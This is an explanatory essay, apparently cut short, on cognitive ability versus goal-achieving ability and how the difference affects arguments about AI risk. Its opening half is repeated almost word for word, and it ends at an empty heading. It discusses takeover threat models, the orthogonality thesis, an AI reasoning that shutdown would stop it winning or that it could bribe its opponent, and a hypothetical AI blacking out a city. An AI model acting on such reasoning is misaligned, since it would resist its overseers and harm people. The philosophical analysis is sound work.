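# Intelligence as Cognitive Ability and Intelligence as the Ability to Achieve Goals: Why the Difference Matters for AI Risk

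## Two meanings of "intelligence"

People who write about artificial intelligence use the word "intelligence" for two different things. One is cognitive ability, which is how well a mind reasons, learns, remembers, plans and understands. The other is goal-achieving ability, which is how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a program or a company. Magnus Vinding, a writer who has argued about the word since 2016, calls the first Intelligence 1, or "individual cognitive abilities", and the second Intelligence 2, or "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals".

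Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes more than cognitive ability. Engineers need cognitive ability to work out the trajectory, design the engine and find out why it blew up on the test stand. But the engineers who did this work in the 1960s also had factories to machine the parts, government funding, nearly three centuries of written physics, and an organisation that got thousands of strangers to build pieces that fitted together. On an empty island, the same engineers would reason as well as before, but they would never reach the Moon.

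Vinding counts everything such a project needs as a tool, including the brain. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) lists the five kinds of tools from Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*: cognitive tools, such as the capacity for language; anatomical tools, such as vocal cords; physical tools in the ordinary sense; cultural tools, meaning the ideas and methods people take over from others; and societal tools, above all an economy so specialised that people can buy laptops no one could build alone. The line between cognitive and cultural tools is blurry, because an engineer who has learned calculus reasons better than the same person untaught, yet the calculus came from other people. Vinding therefore separates cognitive talent, such as the capacity to learn mathematics, from cognitive ability, which includes having learned it.

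Hardly anyone disputes that cognitive ability is part of the ability to achieve goals, since reasoning well helps achieve many of them. The ability to achieve goals clearly depends on other things too, as the engineers on the island would find. People disagree about how large the cognitive part is. Some think it is so large that a big rise in cognitive ability would soon raise the rest as well. Others, including Vinding, think it is modest. Vinding has built two rival models of economic growth, one for each view.

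The phrase "how large a part" is slightly misleading, because the contributions to a Moon flight can't simply be added up. Money can't produce a rocket without engineers, who in turn need money to build what they design. It is more useful to ask what would happen if cognitive ability rose while the factories, funds and organisation stayed the same. The answer depends on the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits the result. A space programme with idle factories and an engine nobody can make work would gain a lot from cleverer people, while one that has a good design and is waiting two years for a launch pad would gain very little.

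### The psychologists' definitions

Psychologists mostly study intelligence as cognitive ability. A much-quoted definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 academics. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted it for the *Wall Street Journal*, and a research journal reprinted it in 1997. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly. These are all mental abilities. The signatories treated success in life as a separate matter, which a high IQ makes more likely but does not guarantee.

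Gottfredson wrote the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and American society. It defended the suggestion that racial gaps in average IQ may be partly genetic, a view that mainstream science now considers discredited. The statement also had less support than the word "mainstream" in its title suggests. Of the 100 academics who answered her invitation to sign, 48 declined, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. The statement's definition of intelligence does not depend on its claims about race, and it is a good enough example of the first meaning.

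Discussions of AI often use two terms from this research. IQ (intelligence quotient) is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average is 100. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the g factor (g for "general") is what scores on the different tests have in common statistically.

### The definitions used in AI

Computer scientists needed a definition of intelligence that would fit machines, and John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, based his on goals. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition involves both meanings, since it treats intelligence as the part of goal-achieving ability that consists of computing. On a Moon flight, for example, calculating the trajectory would count as intelligence,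 but having a launch pad would not. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), gave almost the same definition in a conversation that AIhub published.

McCarthy did not expect tests made for people to measure this in machines. He thought a computer's IQ score would be only weakly correlated with its usefulness. Children who can repeat back a long string of digits tend to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because the exercise measures how much they can hold in mind at once. But the exercise is trivial for even a very limited computer.

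Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dropped the word "computational" in the definition that most AI researchers know, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had gathered some seventy definitions for a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and based their own on what recurred in ten definitions by psychologists. In all ten, intelligence belonged to an individual dealing with an environment, which is everything outside the agent that determines what its actions lead to, including other agents. The definitions also tied intelligence to success, which implies a goal, but they did not specify which one. Their emphasis on learning and adapting implied that the individual cannot know beforehand what it will face, so doing well in a single familiar setting is not enough.

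Some psychologists had already defined intelligence in ways close to the ability to achieve goals. Robert Sternberg preferred the term "successful intelligence", meaning a person's skill in getting what they want from life within their society. David Wechsler, who devised a widely used family of IQ tests, included dealing effectively with the environment in his definition of intelligence. So the two meanings do not divide neatly by profession.

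Legg and Hutter also considered the definition with the 52 signatures and thought it was compatible with theirs but described intelligence at a different level. Reasoning, planning and learning help an agent reach its goals, and on their account intelligence is the effect of such capacities. Other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. This approach makes sense because they wanted a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which a list of human faculties could not provide. They then turned their definition into a mathematical formula.

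In its informal wording, however, the definition includes more than most people would call intelligence. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, an online chapter from 2011, gives a counterexample. If Bill Gates gave somebody ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but nobody would say that he or she had become more intelligent. The chapter's remedy is to take account of the resources an agent uses. Without some such correction, "the ability to achieve goals" covers the whole Moon programme, including its budget.

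Some philosophers still use the broad definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper from the University of California, Riverside, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. It adds that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and so can't be placed on a single scale from stupid to clever.

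### "The only advantage we have over lions"

*Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation Tobias Baumann published in 2017, shows the two meanings in conflict. He and Lukas Gloor, who were both thinking about how AI might develop, discussed the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann found the sentence confused. He argued that humans have the advantage over lions because of their weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that one human without technology rules the Earth about as little as one lion does.

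Gloor answered that a lion could not use the weapons if it had them. He thought tools amplify intelligence. In a bare environment intelligence helps little, which is why the lion eats Einstein but perhaps not the local hunter who knows about lions. In an environment full of tools, a small edge in intelligence can make an enormous difference. He argued that a superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would most likely run out of electricity before it achieved anything, but could achieve much more today.

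Vinding replied to both of them in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. He took "intelligence" in the lions sentence to mean cognitive abilities, and on that reading he thought the sentence simplistic. A competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from lions; it could only think of things that would have helped. Humans stood out, he argued, because they combined upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain able to absorb culture. When Gloor talked of being "more intelligent than the competition", Vinding again objected that this meant cognitive abilities, not the ability to achieve goals, and wrote that "this distinction must be stressed."

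He emphasized a distinction that others had already made. Gloor had used "intelligence" in the sense of "goal-achieving capacity", and Baumann had proposed keeping the word for innate cognitive ability and calling the ability to achieve goals "power". Baumann also suspected that the disagreement was mostly about words.

The disagreement was partly about words. If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, all three men can agree that it does not beat a lion unaided, and Vinding himself calls the human brain necessary for nearly everything people do. But Gloor and Vinding still disagree about causes. Gloor considers general intelligence the most crucial factor, because something has to explain why some people achieve so much more than others in the same society, and because chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society bent on educating them. Vinding replies that the various tools act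 on one another and no single one controls the rest. He compares IQ to a country's GDP, a single informative number that is the product of countless things.

Gloor's point about chimpanzees seems strong to me when applied to species, but weaker as a guide to how much a further rise in cognitive ability would add.

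## Two meanings of "intelligence"

People who write about artificial intelligence use the word "intelligence" for two different things. The first, cognitive ability, is how well a mind reasons, learns, remembers, plans and understands. The second, goal-achieving ability, is how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a program or a company. Magnus Vinding, who has argued about the word since 2016, calls the first Intelligence 1, or "individual cognitive abilities", and the second Intelligence 2, or "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals".

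Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes both cognitive ability and outside resources. Engineers in the 1960s used cognitive ability to work out the trajectory, design the engine and find out why it exploded in tests. They also had factories to machine the parts, government funding, nearly three centuries of written physics, and an organisation that got thousands of strangers to build pieces that fitted together. On an empty island, the same engineers would reason just as well but would never reach the Moon.

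Vinding uses "tool" for everything such a project needs, including the brain. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) lists the five kinds of tools in Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence*: cognitive tools such as the capacity for language, anatomical tools such as vocal cords, physical tools in the ordinary sense, cultural tools (the ideas and methods people learn from others) and societal tools, above all a specialised economy in which people can buy laptops that nobody could build alone. The line between cognitive and cultural tools is blurry, because an engineer who has learned calculus, which other people developed, reasons better than the same engineer would without it. Vinding therefore separates cognitive talent, such as the capacity to learn mathematics, from cognitive ability, which includes having learned it.

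Vinding takes it as uncontroversial that cognitive ability is part of goal-achieving ability, since reasoning well helps achieve many goals. But goal-achieving ability clearly includes more than cognitive ability, as the engineers on the island would find. People disagree about how large a part cognitive ability is. Some think it is so large that a big rise in cognitive ability would soon raise the other abilities too. Others, including Vinding, think it is rather modest, and he has built two competing models of economic growth, one on each view.

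It is slightly misleading to ask how large a part cognitive ability plays in a Moon flight, because the inputs depend on one another. Money buys nothing without engineers, who can produce only drawings without money. A better question is what happens if cognitive ability rises while the factories, funds and organisation stay the same. That depends on the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits the result. Cleverer people would help a space programme a lot if it had idle factories and an engine nobody could make work, but very little if it had a good design and was waiting two years for a launch pad.

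### The psychologists' definitions

Psychologists mostly study intelligence as cognitive ability. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a *Wall Street Journal* statement signed by 52 academics, describes it as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly. The description covers only mental abilities. The signatories treated success in life as separate, and said that a high IQ makes it more likely but does not guarantee it.

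Gottfredson wrote the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and American society. In it she defended the suggestion that racial gaps in average IQ may be partly genetic, a view that mainstream science now considers discredited. Of the 100 academics who answered her invitation to sign, 48 declined for various reasons, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. The definition does not depend on the claims about race, and it is an adequate example of the first meaning.

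Discussions of AI often use two terms from this research, IQ and the g factor. IQ, the intelligence quotient, is a score on a set of mental tests, scaled so that the average is 100. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the g factor (g for "general") is what their scores on the different tests have in common statistically.

### The definitions used in AI

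Computer scientists needed a definition of intelligence that would fit machines. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), by John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition combines both meanings by treating intelligence as the part of goal-achieving ability that consists of computing. In a Moon flight, for example, that part includes working out the trajectory but not the launch pad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it), gave almost the same definition in a conversation that AIhub published.

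McCarthy thought a computer's score on an IQ test, which was made for people, would be only weakly correlated with its usefulness. For example, children who can repeat back a long string of digits tend to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because the exercise measures how much they can hold in mind at once. But even a very limited computer can do this easily.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dropped the word "computational" in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they wrote that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had collected some seventy definitions for a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and based their own on features that recurred in ten definitions by psychologists. In all ten, intelligence belonged to an individual dealing with something outside itself, its environment. The environment is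 everything outside the agent that determines the results of its actions, including other agents. The ten definitions also tied intelligence to success, which implies a goal, though they left open which one. Their stress on learning and adapting implied that the individual cannot know beforehand what it will meet, so doing well in a single familiar setting is not enough.

The two meanings do not divide neatly by profession, because some psychologists have come close to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Robert Sternberg preferred to talk of "successful intelligence", a person's skill at getting what they want from life within their society. David Wechsler, who devised a widely used family of IQ tests, included dealing effectively with the environment in his definition.

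Legg and Hutter also considered the definition with the 52 signatures and thought theirs was compatible with it but more abstract. On their account, intelligence is the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, which help an agent reach its goals. Other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. This abstraction suited their aim of comparing people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale, which a list of human faculties would not allow. They then turned their definition into a mathematical formula.

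In its informal wording, however, the definition includes more than most people would call intelligence. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, an online chapter from 2011, gives a counterexample. If Bill Gates gave somebody ten billion dollars, that person could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but few would say that he or she had become more intelligent. The chapter's remedy is to take account of the resources an agent uses. Without some such correction, the Moon programme's budget would count as part of its intelligence.

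Philosophers still use the broad definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the University of California, Riverside, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. It mainly argues that AI will probably be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so no single scale from stupid to clever can describe it.

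### "The only advantage we have over lions"

The two meanings came into conflict in *Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation with Lukas Gloor that Tobias Baumann published in 2017. They discussed what the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions" implies for AI. Baumann found the sentence confused. He said that humans have the advantage because of their weapons, which came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution, and that a single human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a single lion does.

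Gloor answered that a lion could not use the weapons even if it had them. He saw tools as amplifying intelligence. In an environment with few tools, intelligence helps little, so the lion eats Einstein, though perhaps not the local hunter who knows about lions. In an environment full of tools, an advantage in intelligence can make an enormous difference. He thought a superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would most likely run out of electricity before it achieved anything, whereas the same machine today could achieve much more.

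Vinding replied in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*. He took "intelligence" in the lions sentence to mean cognitive abilities, and thought the sentence simplistic on that reading. He argued that a competent head on a body without arms or legs cannot escape from lions and can only think of the useful things it would like to have. In his view, a combination of upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain able to take up culture set humans apart. When Gloor talked of being "more intelligent than the competition", Vinding again objected that this seemed to mean cognitive abilities and not the ability to achieve goals, and wrote that "this distinction must be stressed".

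He was emphasizing a distinction that others had already drawn. Gloor had used "intelligence" to mean "goal-achieving capacity", and Baumann had proposed reserving the word for innate cognitive ability and calling the ability to achieve goals "power". Baumann suspected that the disagreement was mostly about words.

The dispute was partly about words. If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, all three men can agree that it does not beat a lion unaided, and Vinding himself calls the human brain necessary for what people achieve. A disagreement about causes remains. Gloor still considers general intelligence the most crucial factor, because something has to explain why some people achieve so much more than others, and because even a society bent on producing capable chimpanzees would not get them very far. Vinding replies that the various tools act on one another and none controls the rest.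 He compares IQ to a country's GDP, an informative number that is the product of countless things. The chimpanzees are good evidence that some level of cognitive ability is indispensable, but much weaker evidence about how much more could be achieved by raising it beyond the human level.

A year later, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) made the same distinction in a journal article, *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and the Greek word "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with artifacts. They point out that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. For example, humans had no way to reach the Moon for nearly all of that time.

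### Why the difference matters for AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people on most tasks, though writers disagree on whether those tasks are cognitive tests or real work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive domains. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized period of very rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would follow once AI could improve AI.

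Whether any of these has already arrived can depend on what "intelligence" means. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that four researchers writing in *Nature* hold that today's AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Someone who judges intelligence by real work could accept their evidence and still disagree. The software engineer Ramez Naam, quoted at length in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, sees greater-than-human intelligences all around us. He counts the chipmaker Intel as one, because its people and computers together do what no unaided person could.

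Tests of AI mostly measure cognitive ability, while people's hopes and fears concern what AI will bring about. In mathematics the difference is small, because a proof needs little besides thought. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, and the blog Noahpinion remarked that few people had expected AI to threaten mathematicians before truck drivers. In medicine the difference is large. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) observed that AGI might dramatically speed up the early stages of research, but that a discovery must still get through clinical trials, large-scale manufacturing and regulatory approval before it improves anyone's life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, claims that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress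 in a few years. This claim is about the ability to achieve goals, so high scores on reasoning tests support it only when combined with an argument that laboratories, factories and regulators will keep up or that AI can do without them.

Anyone who has to make or judge a claim that runs from an AI system's intelligence to its effects can take the work in this order:

1. Find out which meaning the argument uses, and whether it switches partway.
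2. Separate the agent's skill from its resources and its situation, so that a rich or well-placed agent does not pass for a clever one.
3. Measure the system's cognitive ability.
4. Measure what the system achieves, and compare that with its test scores.
5. Look at how much of human success comes from cognitive ability, since people are the case with the longest record.
6. Estimate how much faster progress goes when thinking becomes cheap and the other inputs do not.
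7. Write the forecast in terms that events can prove wrong.
8. Assess whether a very intelligent AI could take control, and what it would need besides intelligence to do so.

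## Finding out which meaning an argument uses

An argument about AI can change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through, and readers easily miss the change because each sentence sounds reasonable on its own. A simple substitution will usually expose it:

1. Write the argument out as separate premises and a conclusion.
2. Replace "intelligence" with "cognitive ability" in every line. Ask whether the evidence supports each premise, and then whether the conclusion still follows.
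3. Go back to the original wording and do the same with "ability to achieve goals".
4. Compare the two versions. If the premises are all believable only when the meaning changes from one line to the next, the argument lacks a step. Usually the missing step is that more cognitive ability would bring a greater ability to achieve goals in the case at hand. Write that down as a premise of its own and look for evidence about it.

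In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends a similar method for disagreements, called the method of elimination, in which the two sides stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree. He borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and a group of people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once the group notices this, they have nothing left to argue about.

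Words sometimes matter in their own right. Chalmers mentions laws and contracts, where people have to settle what a term covers before they can tell whether anyone has broken them. A forecast can usually avoid the word "superintelligence", but a treaty that banned superintelligence would have to define it, even if the definition were artificial.

### A worked example

One argument is that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, AI will be more intelligent than humans, and so AI will dominate humans. Replacing "intelligence" with "cognitive ability" gives quite a different result from replacing it with "the ability to achieve goals."

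| Line of the argument | "Cognitive ability" | "Ability to achieve goals" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans dominate other animals through it | Open to dispute | True almost by definition |
| AI will have more of it than humans | Test scores are direct evidence | Test scores are not enough |
| So AI will dominate humans | Does not follow without a further premise | Follows |

If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, the argument's first premise is open to dispute, since Vinding and others attribute much of humans' advantage over other animals to hands, speech and accumulated culture. Even if they are wrong, the conclusion is doubtful. Human ancestors may have gained their advantage by crossing a threshold, such as becoming able to pass on inventions reliably, and an AI that reasons better than people need not cross a second threshold of that kind.

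If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the first line amounts to little more than the claim that animals that achieve their goals are good at achieving them. The conclusion does follow, at least where AI and people have incompatible goals. But the argument now depends on the second line, which is a stronger claim than it seems. To dominate humanity, AI must be better at achieving goals than humanity as a whole, including its armies, courts and power stations, and not just better than one person at a desk.

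*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a benchmark score can show that a system can solve particular problems, but is little guide to how the system's outputs reach the world or whether safeguards hold. A model that only produces text has few direct means of action, though it may still have a lot of influence if people or software act on what it writes.

### Three meanings in *Superintelligence*

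In longer, published arguments, the meaning can shift several times. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the risk from very intelligent AI a serious subject. James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, found three conceptions of intelligence in it. On page 22, Bostrom means the whole range of human cognitive abilities. On pages 70 and 76, he treats intelligence as a single quantity, something like IQ, that can go up or down. On page 107, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

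Fodor complains that Bostrom uses whichever conception of intelligence suits the step he is defending. In arguing for an intelligence explosion, Bostrom reasons that building AI is one of the things humans do with their minds, so an AI that exceeds humans at everything would also be better at building AI. Here intelligence covers the whole range of human mental abilities. But he then has intelligence grow exponentially, which makes sense only if it is a single quantity. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Fodor finds this plausible for an AI that merely plans, but very hard to believe of one that also excels at moral philosophy, poetry and examining its own desires.

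He summed up his judgments for four outcomes that matter to Bostrom's case. The "superpowers" are six skills, including hacking, social manipulation and technological research.

| Conception of intelligence | Very rapid self-improvement | Every superpower | Absurd goals | Goals stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human range | Very unlikely | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Single quantity | Likely | Very unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
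| Planning skill | Unclear | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No row makes every outcome likely, and Fodor calls this fatal to the argument.

The wording does shift, but some of the entries are too confident. A reader who commented on the essay called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. The reader is right that this is mathematically possible. If an AI has two skills, such as writing code (x) and designing experiments (y), and each speeds up improvement in the other, so that dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx with a and b positive, then both grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), although no variable in the equations stands for "intelligence". Defining the word can't settle whether real skills reinforce each other that strongly, which is a question about AI research.

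Fodor's three conceptions also show a limit of the substitution test. All three are kinds of cognitive ability, so someone who substituted only the two standard phrases would miss the shift between conceptions. When a text defines intelligence in its own way, the test needs to include those definitions too.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a similar criticism of the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstructed the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligent AI might pursue goals that lead to human extinction, with nobody able to stop it.

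The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict a loss of control imagine a mind like ours but more capable in every way, which the two philosophers call general intelligence. People who defend the orthogonality thesis use the word to mean skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

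They then tried to make the argument work with one meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, a mind that exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. For example, someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to reject that goal.

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, yet it endangers nobody, because it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that being switched off would stop it from winning, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to widen its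 view as the general does has no obvious reason to stop just before asking whether winning at Go is worth it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but he saw little reason for it to change them. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard it should nearly always keep its goal. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker changes its goal, and offering a huge number of paperclips if it does.

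Müller and Cannon had also complained that defenders of the orthogonality thesis seem to let an AI think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answered that an AI could consider both thoughts but would not necessarily accept them, since a clever mind is less likely than a stupid one to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means Go games won, the second thought is false.

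Häggström concedes that the AI would give up its paperclips if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, though he admits that his own case is slightly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He thinks the possibility lowers the risk but does not remove it.

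In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung thinks even this concession goes too far. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right will feel some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards that view. Dung points out that the view concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If an AI calls killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, the view implies only that its judgment was not sincere.

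Müller and Cannon are right that an AI needs a broad understanding of the world to be dangerous in the way the argument describes, and that writers often define intelligence more narrowly when they defend the orthogonality thesis. But Häggström and Dung are right that this doesn't defeat the argument. An AI could be able to question a goal without having a reason to drop it, so the orthogonality thesis remains believable for general intelligence. Human history also supports the thesis. When Cannon invited comments on the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one reader replied that generally intelligent people have had goals as different as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and exterminating whole peoples.

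Häggström is less convincing when he proposes to regard all intelligence as instrumental, because that is largely a choice of words. His paperclip maker also has one fixed goal that it knows perfectly. People don't have such a goal, and an AI trained on human text may not either. Its goals might change, though not necessarily for the better.

The orthogonality thesis shows only that bad goals are possible, but estimating the risk requires knowing how likely they are. The other premise, that AI would definitely escape human control, is stronger than it has to be. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape, and the reply on behalf of the paper granted that the argument perhaps didn't require certainty.

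Both sides discuss general and instrumental intelligence mostly as qualities of a mind. The step from cognitive ability to the ability to achieve goals occurs in the premise that superintelligent AI "would be out of human control", which Müller and Cannon accept. Under the substitution test, this premise is nearly true by definition if superintelligence means a superior ability to achieve goals, but it needs considerable argument if superintelligence means superior thinking.

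### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls being asked what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

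He considered defining intelligence as skill at abstract reasoning instead. But the most powerful people are not the best abstract reasoners, and he guessed that power might correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height. "The physicists are not running the world," he wrote. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He concluded that people tend to confuse AI that is superb at science and technology with AI that seeks power. He expects automated firms to matter more than a lone mastermind.

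The Stalin example is a good objection to the loose definition, but only because it counts Stalin's office as part of Stalin. As an unknown foreigner in a distant village, he would have achieved far less.

The remark about physicists shows less than it seems to. Persuading people, guessing what a rival will do and knowing when to wait are part of cognitive ability, just as physics is. If physicists don't rule, that may be because physics is only a small part of cognitive ability. Power also depends on ambition, luck and position, and when several things matter, the most powerful person will rarely rank highest on any one of them, even if each matters a lot.

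Patel allows that an AI might have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he thinks the tasks companies now train AI on, such as coding, have little to do with power. A comment under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical AI that combines a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and runs as thousands of cooperating copies. Nothing in the essay rules out such an AI. But Patel's point about authority still holds. Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and having all his skills would not give an AI that legitimacy.

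### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They define intelligence in terms of "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, they compare the word "intelligence" to "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, they count anything that does the work of predicting and steering as intelligent, however it works inside.

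Anyone can score predictions objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and wants the highest reward on average. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to the right answer, it does best by claiming 100%. If they reward it by the logarithm of that probability, it does best by answering 80%. Good predictors therefore tend towards the same answers, whereas two equally skilled generals on opposite sides steer towards opposite results. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the orthogonality thesis. They expect it to make AI hard to control, because training that makes a system more capable doesn't automatically give it the goals its makers want.

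Prediction falls under cognitive ability, while steering is close to the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky and Soares openly ask readers not to think of "artificial book smarts", and they don't object to people defining "intelligence" differently elsewhere.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the definition builds in the conclusion, because if intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. The reviewer argues that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict traffic without being able to clear it.

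The objection is right that a definition can't do any harm by itself, but a definition does change what other sentences mean. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, "Companies will build AI more intelligent than any human" means that they will build something better than any human at changing the world to suit its aims. High exam marks are evidence that an AI can predict well, but evidence that it can steer events has to come from what AI systems do when they act. The examples of the economist and Google Maps show that understanding can exist without the ability to act, but they don't show that the two will stay separate. The reviewer's claim that language models have no ability to act in the world is out of date, since companies now train them to plan and carry out long tasks with software tools.

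### Common errors

The same few mistakes turn up again and again, and each leaves a recognisable trace.

- A tautology is true whatever happens. "A superintelligence would get past any safeguard" is one if the writer would refuse to call anything a superintelligence that a safeguard had stopped. The cure is to ask what event would count against the sentence.
- When the meaning shifts between premises, the evidence and the conclusion usually concern different things. The writer cites test scores and ends with control, wealth or extinction.
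- Some writers take "cognitive" to mean only scientific. Their clever people are all physicists, chess players and professors, and they treat charm or political judgment as the opposite of intelligence.
- Replacing "intelligence" with another vague word only moves the problem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that few arguments about AI seeking power discuss what power is. One leading theorem on the subject takes it to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an AI could gain some of that without disempowering humanity.

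The opposite error is to dismiss a risk because somebody has described it ambiguously. The reviewer in Reason comes close to this, first objecting to a "linguistic sleight of hand" in the definition and then concluding that the whole case rests on thought experiments and extrapolation. An ambiguity shows that an argument is incomplete, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Müller and Cannon avoid the mistake by ending with a warning that they may be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Dung adds in a footnote that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being superior in a few strategically important domains.

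Often the best remedy is to restate the risk without the word "intelligence". For example, an AI system could black out a city if it were better than human experts at breaking into computers, had access to a power company's network and pursued a goal its makers did not intend. Someone who doubts this can say whether they doubt the skill, the access or the goal.

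## Separating an agent's skill from its resources and situation

Whether an AI system could black out a city depends partly on its skill and partly on its access, and "ability to achieve goals" covers both. Formulas help separate the two by giving each its own symbol. The formulas here use little more than adding and averaging.

### The value of one policy in one environment

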